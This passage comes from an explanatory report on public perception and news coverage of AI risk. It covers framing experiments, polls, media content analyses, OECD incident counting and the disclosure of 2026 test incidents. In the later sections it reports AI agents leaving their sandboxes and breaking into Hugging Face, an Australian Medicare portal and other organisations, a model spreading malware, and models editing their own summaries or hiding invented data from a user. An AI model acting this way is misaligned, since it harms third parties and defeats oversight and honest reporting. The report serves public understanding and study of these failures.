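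Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to measuring attitudes to risk. They gave 718 American adults seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Some people read a version with human-like wording, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same articles with plainer wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. They also said whether they agreed with statements about losing control, for example that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI.

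The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including those on blame and loss of control. For language models alone, however, the results were inconclusive for loss of control and for the responsibility of the user and the AI system. These results matter most here, so the study doesn't prove that wording has no effect on those measures.

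A further 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but the result on loss of control was inconclusive. It seems that what an article says about danger can change some opinions in one sitting, while changing the verbs in a neutral explainer does very little. Years of reading about AI in the same terms might have a larger effect, which Hou and colleagues acknowledge their experiment couldn't detect.

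Inie, Druga and colleagues found a similar result in an earlier experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human-like terms and some in plain terms, and found no overall difference in trust. The kind of product seemed to matter more.

The closest test of how calling AI a "tool" affects judgments of responsibility concerned a painting. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) cites an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which people gave an AI system more responsibility for creating a painting if they had read that it was a human-like agent than if they had read that it was a mere tool. According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), the agent description also moved some credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developer, whereas critics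 of human-like language usually fear that it lets developers escape responsibility. However, findings about credit for a painting may not apply to decisions about who should pay for an accident.

### Does it matter what the AI did?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used an invented crime to show that people change their judgements a lot when the events change. In every version, an AI system hacked bank accounts and people lost money, but the researchers varied who had decided what. Just over 50 British and American participants read each version and rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

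| Version of the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User told the AI to make money; AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

When the AI only followed orders, participants treated it much like a tool and put most of the blame on the user. When the AI chose the method, they put more blame on it than on the user, even though it carried out the same hacking in both versions. Having the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

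When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. So they weren't simply treating AI as a person. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause and attributed less to the user, but no less to the AI.

*Human Attribution of Causality* varied the facts of a story and Hou and colleagues varied the wording, so the two studies don't measure the same thing. Still, the large effect in the first study suggests that people who hear "AI is just a tool" will stop applying the idea to a case once they learn that the AI picked a harmful method on its own. A short news story may leave that detail out.

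This may be because people assign responsibility according to how free an actor seems. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people hold humans more responsible when they see the AI as less autonomous. If so, calling AI a tool could shift blame to humans by making the system seem less independent, but this would need to be tested separately.

### Does the tool framing reduce support for regulation?

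Nobody knows yet whether calling AI "just a tool" changes how people see its risks, but it plausibly could. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a common pattern in risk research, in which people who see a technology as more beneficial also see it as less risky. The word "tool" draws attention to what AI is useful for, so it could make the dangers seem smaller.

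Calling AI a "tool" might also affect attitudes through trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who saw greater risks were more likely to support regulation, while those with more trust in AI companies and AI technology were less likely to. This survey and the experiment by Chen and colleagues may suggest, but don't establish, that the word "tool" increases trust and that trust then reduces support for regulation.

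But both halves of that argument are uncertain. The tool video produced more trust only when compared with a video about companions. The survey shows a correlation, which could arise because people who dislike regulation in general also tend to trust companies. None of the experiments above tested the argument directly by giving people the same incident report with "tool" in one version and "agent" in the other, then asking whether they wanted stricter rules.

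### Are people more afraid of AI or of the people who use it?

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, but many worry about both. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose between the two, 52 percent chose misuse by humans and 33 percent chose autonomous agents.

In a CBS News poll published in September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do harm. The Quinnipiac poll found the same order, but its 33 percent figure makes concern about autonomous AI look like a minority view. The results differ because Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two concerns, so someone who was very worried about autonomous AI but slightly more worried about human misuse counted only towards the 52 percent who chose misuse.

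The 52 percent therefore do not necessarily think AI is just a tool. Some may believe that AI can't act against its instructions. Others may think it can but consider fraud and deepfakes more urgent, which is a sensible view for someone who has received a scam call with a cloned voice.

Being more concerned about misuse doesn't mean being relaxed about AI. In the same poll, 91 percent said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. At most 9 percent didn't, so at least 43 of the 52 percent who were more concerned about humans must have. They might want different guardrails from the other respondents, though. Checking who can use a model would help against criminals, but it wouldn't stop an agent from exceeding an honest customer's instructions.

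### How good is the case for calling AI a tool?

The best argument for calling AI a tool is that it keeps people accountable. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that if a system seems to have intentions and an identity, people may shift responsibility from its developers to the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident. If everyone talks about the car's poor judgement, they may forget to ask about the company that built it. In the extreme case, companies could escape blame by pointing to their "agent", which they couldn't do with an ordinary tool.

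In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades, because people and organisations take time to adopt new inventions. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species.

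Narayanan and Kapoor's view is considerably more careful than "just a tool". They don't claim that AI is harmless, and they expect people to control it through ordinary engineering and oversight, such as monitoring systems, limiting what they can access and building in ways to shut them down. They also argue that companies won't give important work to a system until it has proved reliable at less important work, so one that badly misreads its instructions should fail early, before it can do much damage.

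The main alternative to calling AI a tool is to describe it as an agent that pursues goals. The best defence of this comes from Dennett, who thought that people could usefully explain a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win, without claiming that it has feelings. Thinking of the computer as a tool for playing chess doesn't help them predict its next move. Similarly, a person who thinks of a coding agent as trying to get its tests to pass will be less surprised when it rewrites the tests. Describing AI as an agent is useful because it helps people predict behaviour, whatever turns out to be true about machine minds.

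Both descriptions must fit cases where agents do things nobody asked for. According to METR's investigation, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated but broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident contradicts the claim that AI does only what its users tell it to do. It also strengthens the case for holding OpenAI responsible, though it doesn't show that the agents had desires.

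*AI as Normal Technology* is easier to reconcile with such an incident, because its argument allows for accidents. Factories explode and aircraft crash, and engineers respond by improving them. But the incident weakens the argument that unreliable systems will fail early and with little harm. These agents were still being tested when they broke into another company's computers, so the failure came early but reached beyond the laboratory. One case doesn't show whether ordinary engineering will be enough for more capable systems, and the essay's forecast of slow change over decades could hold even if tests need much stronger containment.

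Calling AI an agent has the opposite weakness, because it can lead people to expect too much. Someone who learns that an agent left its test environment may imagine a lasting plan to escape, when the researchers only observed a series of actions in one task. The description also doesn't show how often this happens. In the invented test from the beginning, the model got online in 8 of 100 runs, and a reader who pictures an agent determined to get out will find the other 92 hard to explain.

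"Tool" is a reasonable word for a system that drafts letters a person reads before sending. The word becomes less useful as the system takes more steps without approval. In both cases, "just" is harder to defend than "tool", because it implies that nothing can happen except what the user intended.

### Can "rogue AI" hide a company's negligence?

Words such as "rogue" and "wants" create the opposite problem. "Rogue" suggests a system that used to be loyal and then changed its mind. A fair account of the invented test needs to include both that the evaluator had switched off the safeguards and used a flawed sandbox, and that the model exploited the flaw after being told to stay offline. "AI goes rogue" leaves out what the evaluator did, and "evaluator uses faulty sandbox" leaves out what the model did.

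Headlines may encourage the more dramatic picture. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sanguinetti and Palomo on how newspapers convey anxiety by depicting AI as opaque and outside human control. The study found that headlines became more negative after the release of ChatGPT.

There is surprisingly little evidence that describing AI in human-like terms makes people blame companies less. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording had little or no effect on how responsible people thought the developer was, even when the analysis included only the articles on language models. Carro and Lagnado's participants saw the developer as an important cause of the harm. People seem able to think both that an AI system did something bad and that the company behind it is at fault. But Hou and colleagues used neutral explanatory articles, and a story that blames a "rogue" system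 for a real accident might affect readers differently.

Calling AI a tool can also protect companies. *What Makes Creation Human?* notes that people are often more willing to hold users accountable for harm from AI output, and a developer benefits from that tendency when it describes every failure as misuse of its tool. If an agent deletes a customer's database, "the user gave it bad instructions" and "the agent went rogue" both leave out whether the developer had tested for this kind of failure and released the product anyway.

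## What do the news media report about AI risk, and what do they leave out?

About four in ten English-language news articles on AI mention some harm or risk, most often to jobs, elections, privacy or equal treatment. Extinction and loss of control over AI appear in roughly 3 percent. Nobody seems to have counted how often the news covers the tests that safety researchers run.

### Is the press for or against AI?

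Industry prompted most British articles on AI in 2018 and influenced their content. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream outlets and found that reporters often repeated companies' claims about what AI could do without mentioning that its effects were disputed. Reporters also treated AI mainly as a private business matter, which left little room to discuss what governments should do about it. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination.

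Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and her coauthors of 30 studies, most of which similarly found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

Leading American newspapers were more cautious, at least in the period before ChatGPT. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. Few articles made grand promises about AI, and more complained that it had fallen short of earlier promises. Because the articles predate ChatGPT, they don't show how these newspapers cover AI today.

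Tone varied a lot with the sources. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product described, 46 percent of those that also quoted others, and 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Talking to outsiders may well make reporters more critical, but the choice of subject could explain much of the difference, because a reporter describing a new product will call its maker and one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics. Activists, the most critical group, appeared in only eight of the 208 articles.

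Most of the criticism had little to do with severe risks. Fifty-three percent of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, such as being clumsy or erratic. Only about 10 percent mentioned crime, war or security, 9 percent mentioned unforeseen risks or runaway development, and very few mentioned a threat to human existence. An article that criticizes AI for not working well enough suggests, if anything, that dangerous abilities are a long way off. Counting positive and negative articles is therefore a poor way to tell whether readers hear about safety research.

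Studies that include the period after ChatGPT's launch also find mixed coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The analysis found more criticism than people had assumed. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

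The best figures for 2025 come from Denmark. For *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 1,189 articles and kept the 498 that dealt with AI in Danish companies. They rated 47 percent of these as positive, 32 percent as neutral and 21 percent as negative. Coverage was much more positive in the trade press (54 percent positive, 11 percent negative) than in the national media (38 percent positive, 34 percent negative).

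Tone is hard to code, even for people. In their first trial, Vestergaard and colleagues used five grades, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the articles. They then cut the grades to three. They also judged tone from the headline and subheading alone, so a negative article with a positive headline counts as positive. Because they studied only business, they had no category for safety risks.

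### Which risks do reporters write about?

The largest study of AI harms in the news, by Allaham and colleagues, covers 27 countries. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the 16,312 that reported a negative effect. GPT-4o then summarised each effect and sorted the summaries into categories that the researchers had developed by hand on a sample of 1,060.

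About half of the 16,312 articles (50.6 percent) reported risks to society. The most common of these concerned the economy (25.3 percent), including lost jobs, and the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people, especially in politics (18.5 percent). A third of the articles reported legal risks and risks to people's rights, mainly loss of privacy (13.6 percent) and discrimination (13.0 percent). Existential risk, a category that also included loss of control and misalignment, appeared in 7.24 percent, and environmental damage in 1.86 percent.

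The 7.24 percent is a share of the articles that reported some harm. As a share of all 42,853 articles about AI, it comes to 2.8 percent.

The sorting was fairly rough. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score means that a classifier finds most of the true cases and seldom raises a false alarm. Allaham and colleagues therefore kept only the six categories out of 12 in which it found at least 70 percent of the true cases. One of the categories they dropped was system and operational risks, which covers poor performance, safety failures and disruptions of service. So the results omit a good part of what safety researchers call malfunctions, and the figure for existential risk can't be used as a substitute for the missing data.

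A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), fills part of that gap. It examined 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, of which 12,385 reported a harm. It used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90 on a hand-coded sample of 300 summaries. The two studies cover the same months and draw on the same news archive, so they don't confirm each other the way two separate samples would.

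In this study, "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.0 percent of the American articles that reported a harm and 21.4 percent of the Israeli ones. Both figures are well above 7.24 percent, but the category is very broad and includes chatbots that make mistakes as well as systems that escape human control. American outlets on the left mostly wrote about unreliable systems, for example how easily people could break ChatGPT's guardrails. Outlets on the right wrote more about extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. Readers of both might say they had seen a story about AI safety, even though the stories covered very different problems.

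News outlets can also report often on misuse while rarely covering the kinds that evaluators study. Articles about "malicious actors and misuse" ranged from 31.1 percent of the harm articles in the United States to 38.6 percent in Australia. The category includes cyberattacks and weapons, which developers test for, but many of the examples from American outlets are about politics. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government would misuse AI to push a left-wing agenda, while left-leaning outlets warned that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. Allaham and colleagues found very few articles in the left-leaning outlets about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

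Both studies could use only articles that were free to read. The researchers downloaded 26 percent of the relevant articles for the first study and 18 percent for the second. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links blocked the rest. Newspapers that employ specialist AI reporters often charge for access, so the two studies may make the coverage look shallower than it was. Both studies also end in October 2024, before there was much to report about AI agents.

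| Study | Articles | Coding | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 from three US dailies, July 2021–June 2022 | By hand | 46% mainly benefits, 37% mainly costs |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 42,853, January 2022–October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked on 1,060 summaries | 38% report a harm; 7.24% of those report existential risk |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 31,252, January 2022–October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked on 300 summaries | 40% report a harm; 20.0% of those in the US concern system safety, failures and limitations |
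| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 on AI in Danish companies, 2025 | By hand | 47% positive, 21% negative |

### How does the OECD count incidents?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts AI harms by scanning the news automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor then takes the events about AI, roughly 1,000 a day.

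A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest. An event is an "incident" if the use, development or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm. The models then process the articles about the event and change its label if most of them support the other one. Finally, another model compares the event with similar ones already in the monitor and merges any duplicates.

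Each event counts once, however many articles cover it, so a cyberattack reported worldwide adds as much to the total as a lawsuit that only one local paper reported.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses the term "hazard" very broadly. In late February 2026, its hazards included Tesla's plan to bring robotaxis to Europe and supervised trials of Tesla's self-driving cars in Abu Dhabi with no reported harm. Its incidents included a recall of Ford vehicles over a software fault that could disable trailer lights and brakes, 4,000 layoffs at the payments company Block, and the use of AI in coursework by two students at a German university. The OECD later added a forecast titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI". Most safety researchers would not call any of these an AI safety incident, except possibly the Ford recall.

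Even the daily total is unclear. The OECD states in its description of the method that the 1,000 daily events yield around 10 incidents or hazards, but in a note below the same table it states that the monitor detects 30 a day on average. The lower number fits an outside report, the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, which put the average for 2025 at about 330 a month, or 11 a day. The higher number may be more recent, or may include duplicates that the monitor later merges.

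### How can the number of incidents rise while their share falls?

The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if other AI news has grown faster.

Incidents and hazards make up a smaller share of AI news whenever the total number of AI events grows by a larger factor than they do. For example, if 100 of 5,000 AI events in one month are incidents or hazards, their share is 2 percent. If the figures three years later are 330 of 20,000, the number of incidents and hazards has more than tripled, but their share has fallen to 1.65 percent because the total has quadrupled.

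A falling share doesn't mean that AI is getting safer. The total includes stories about product launches, stock prices and speeches, so a wave of stories about investment would lower the share even if the number of accidents stayed the same. Finding out whether AI is getting safer would require dividing the number of incidents by how much people use AI, which the monitor doesn't measure.

The count can rise even if AI isn't getting more dangerous, because more people are using AI or because reporters have become more interested in accidents. The OECD also switched from an older kind of machine learning to a new counting method in November 2024, and it has been relabelling earlier events with the new method. Until it finishes, differences between years such as 2022 and 2025 may be partly due to the change in method.

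The same arithmetic applies to individual risks. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes and sorts them by whether their share of the coverage is rising, falling or fluctuating. If stories about fake videos multiply, privacy can be classed as falling even though newspapers report more privacy violations than before.

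### What can't incident databases show?

A database built from news reports can't include incidents the news missed. For example, an AI agent might delete a small company's records. If the developer pays for the damage and the company keeps quiet, no article appears and the incident never enters the database. A researcher who later checks how often agents delete records finds few cases. When a journalist asks whether the problem is worth a story, the researcher says it's rare, so the lack of coverage is used as evidence that there is nothing to cover.

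This circularity is hard to notice because a list of incidents looks complete whether it contains nearly all of them or one in a hundred. In a survey, by contrast, researchers can see when someone has skipped a question.

The OECD, which runs one of these databases, calls media-reported incidents "only the tip of the iceberg". Its *AI Incidents* explains that it started with the news because many other incidents never become public. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, or whether they resemble the reported ones. Reporters can easily find fake videos of celebrities because the videos are public, but a failure inside a company's own systems usually comes out only if somebody there decides to disclose it. News-based counts probably miss far more of these failures than of the fake videos, and the failures are what safety researchers most want to know about.

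Media attention shapes which incidents are recorded in the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect reports partly by hand. Robots and self-driving cars were among its most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. After that, reports about self-driving cars grew rapidly and reports about robots dropped off. According to the database, this suggests that journalists had moved on from robots. Robots may also have become safer, but the reports alone can't show whether that contributed to the decline.

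In 2026 the AI Incident Database added a cluster of incidents from Kosovo after an editor saw reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards in time. The database warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm happened in a place, at a company or in a given period (AI Incident Database, 2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 incidents added between February and April, many of them older events that the editors had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. Presumably, many more incidents reported in other languages are still missing.

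The same doubt applies to striking trends. TIME reported that incidents in which malicious people used AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Scammers certainly have better tools than they did then, but part of the rise could come from reporters and editors looking harder, so we can't conclude that the danger is eight times greater.

Content analyses can also have this problem. To find articles for their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used 31 search terms taken from The New York Times and nine from 2,724 articles linked to entries in the AI Incident Database. This is a sensible way to find the words journalists use, but it works less well for a subject they have rarely written about, because its vocabulary is less likely to be on the list.

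In principle, researchers could estimate how many incidents are missing. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, say 100, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 they catch are marked, the lake probably holds about 500. Two lists of incidents could serve as the two catches. But the method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two lists drawn from the same newspapers would overlap heavily, so the estimate would be much too low.

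A better second list would come from sources other than the news. The OECD plans to accept direct submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. In 2025 the American nonprofit MITRE opened a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems, according to the Anti-Corruption Report. Confidential reports could help researchers estimate what is missing, although they won't inform the public directly.

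### Is the coverage thin?

People who call coverage of AI risk "thin" may mean that it takes up a small share of AI news, that reporters cover some harms more than others, or that the stories contain little detail. The evidence differs for each claim.

Around 40 percent of AI articles mention a harm, but severe risks get a small share of the coverage. Existential risk appeared in 2.8 percent of the articles from 27 countries. In the six-country study, about 8 percent of American articles mentioned system safety, failures and limitations, a broad category that includes ordinary chatbot mistakes. This estimate assumes that American articles mentioned harm about as often as the rest. Whether this is too little coverage is partly a matter of judgment. About a third of Americans take the possibility of extinction very seriously, so 3 percent seems low. But hardly any of them put AI among their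 most important political issues, and an editor could reasonably think that readers care more about their jobs. These figures predate the incidents of 2026, and the share is probably higher now.

Reporters clearly cover some AI risks more than others. Economic risks got about 14 times as many articles as environmental ones in the 27-country study, and right-leaning outlets gave existential risk more attention than left-leaning ones did (9.1 against 6.8 percent of their articles about harms). Uneven coverage can be reasonable, though, because scams with cloned voices hurt people every day, while no AI system has come close to wiping out humanity. Showing that reporters neglect a harm requires knowing how common it is, and the usual source for that is a database built from reporters' own articles. Past frequency is also a poor guide to how much coverage the most severe risks deserve, because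 safety research aims to prevent them from happening even once.

Lack of detail matters most for safety research, but there is almost no evidence on how common it is in news coverage. Allaham and colleagues reduced each article to short summaries of the harms it mentioned, and Vestergaard and colleagues coded tone from headlines. A story that explains an evaluation step by step and one that says in passing that AI might kill everyone could each count as one article about existential risk.

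None of these studies reports how many articles covered an evaluation, an outside evaluator or a system card. A researcher could count them fairly easily by searching a news archive for "system card" and for names such as METR and the AI Security Institute, and could then check whether each article says who ran the test, how many times, and under what conditions. The search would miss articles that describe a test without using any of those terms, so the total would be a minimum.

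## Why do evaluations and incidents get so little detailed coverage?

Evaluations rarely produce anything that looks like news, and when one goes wrong, the developer usually decides when outsiders hear about it. By the time reporters can write about an incident, it may be months old, and they often have only the company's account. These delays can be traced almost day by day in several cases from 2026. Evidence about newsrooms is scarcer and comes mostly from a few people's observations rather than surveys of AI reporters.

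### Why is a test result rarely news?

In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that an event is more likely to become news if it unfolds in about the time between a newspaper's issues. Newspapers ignore the building of a dam, for example, but cover its opening. Most evaluations are like the building of the dam. A team runs the same tasks hundreds of times and gets a percentage, or concludes that it couldn't rule something out. Nobody gets hurt, there is nothing to photograph, and the result may differ only slightly from the previous model's.

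Anthropic's model Mythos 5 has been the subject of both test results and an incident involving its ability to hack, but only the incident has a date and a victim for reporters to write about. According to the company's post *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model's system card covered two sets of tests of how well models find new security flaws. The same post disclosed that during another test, Mythos 5 had published malicious software on the open internet. The software ran on 15 real computers, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems.

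Anthropic didn't name any of the organisations that its models had broken into, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Without names, reporters can't ask the victims what harm the break-ins did or whether the developer's account is true.

An incident gets much more attention when the victim is famous. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. There is no evidence that it saw anyone's medical records, and officials at first rated the impact as low. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, which is arguably no less serious. But every Australian has heard of Medicare. The prime minister announced the breach himself, the government set up a taskforce, and a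 senator got almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages released.

### What happens on launch day?

Developers often publish their safety findings on the day they release a new model, when reporters have the least time for them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosures of misalignment had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or added them to the system card for a new model.

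When an AI developer holds a finding for a system card, the finding comes out later, and reporters have less time for it because they are also covering the product. A case of misalignment from months earlier is easy to miss in a long technical document. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a system card same-day stories use, so this is a likely but unproven cause of thin coverage.

The coverage of six misalignment reports that OpenAI released on 16 September 2026, with no new model alongside them, gives some support to this idea. ITPro covered all six, including the 27 instances OpenAI had found of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* described a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. General newspapers rarely give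 that much detail about a test.

The timing could also explain why the six reports attracted attention, because reporters had been writing about runaway agents since July. The same reports might have attracted little attention a year earlier.

### Who decides when the public finds out?

In all three cases below, the developer knew about the incident before the public did. The gap was about a week for Anthropic, six weeks for OpenAI and at least seven weeks for Google.

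| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May 2026 | July | Date not public | 18 September, by The Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic's Claude, three organisations | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |

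#### OpenAI and Medicare

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from the government's emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into the portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.

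On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check the inbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours later.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have shortened only the time after OpenAI noticed, and OpenAI could have noticed sooner only by monitoring its agents better.

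The government was slow too. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until 19 September. By then officials were worried that OpenAI might disclose the breach first. On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about it "without mutual agreement".

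Some secrecy made sense, because announcing a flaw before fixing it helps attackers. That reason became much weaker once the portal was offline, though officials were still checking how far the agent had got. The public heard eight days later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, speaking in New York, announced the breach, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

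The first account of the breach was also incomplete. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. In its public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the incident and for its own response. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

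The statement also covers three other Australian government sites, two of them run by states, and what happened varied a lot between them. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public. A headline saying that four government sites were breached would therefore be wrong about the institute.

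#### Google and Gemini

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a hacking test, but Google said nothing publicly about the incidents until The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers, ran the test. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the test used a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that the model had internet access by mistake. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September.

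According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google said that the break-ins at three companies didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. It compared them to a "bug bounty", a scheme in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws in its systems and pays them for it. The comparison is weak because the three companies hadn't invited Gemini to do this. Google's better argument is that it had told the companies about the break-ins and that the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

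That last point would have been worth reporting in July. Google also doesn't regard the incidents as misalignment, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. That view is defensible if the model thought it was doing what the test required, but outsiders couldn't judge it because Google had decided not to tell them about the incidents.

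#### Anthropic and Claude

Anthropic took months to discover that its models had hacked organisations during testing, but it published much faster once it knew. It began reviewing its old hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, though it couldn't reach one of them, and published its account on 30 July. An Associated Press report, carried by PBS as *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), followed a day later.

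Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it reached had noticed the break-ins at the time, so for most of the period between April and July nobody was hiding them. Later counts of incidents from spring 2026 will include these only because one company's embarrassment led another to search 141,006 test runs.

Anthropic's account is also far more useful to a reporter than a short statement from a spokesperson. It reports that there were six runs, which of Anthropic's safeguards were off, and how each model reacted to signs that its target was real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic chose what to include and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but the details at least allow outsiders to dispute that description.

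#### Outside evaluators

A commercial evaluator may know about several incidents long before the public does. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Irregular's faulty tests affected OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks. Constantin argues that people therefore heard about a series of models escaping, when the cause was largely one problem at one supplier.

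That's a fair account of how the models got online, but it doesn't explain what they did next. Anthropic's three models behaved differently after they came across evidence that the systems were real. If all four companies had published together, reporters could have compared how each company's models behaved when the same thing went wrong.

The companies' accounts also don't fully match. Constantin reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but Anthropic describes finding the incidents itself and then notifying Irregular. Both could be true if each informed the other, but reporters relying on different accounts would credit different companies with the discovery.

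An evaluator that doesn't need a developer's permission can publish before the developer does. On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. A private testing company whose customers are AI developers has less freedom to do this and could lose business if it does.

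#### OpenAI's new rules

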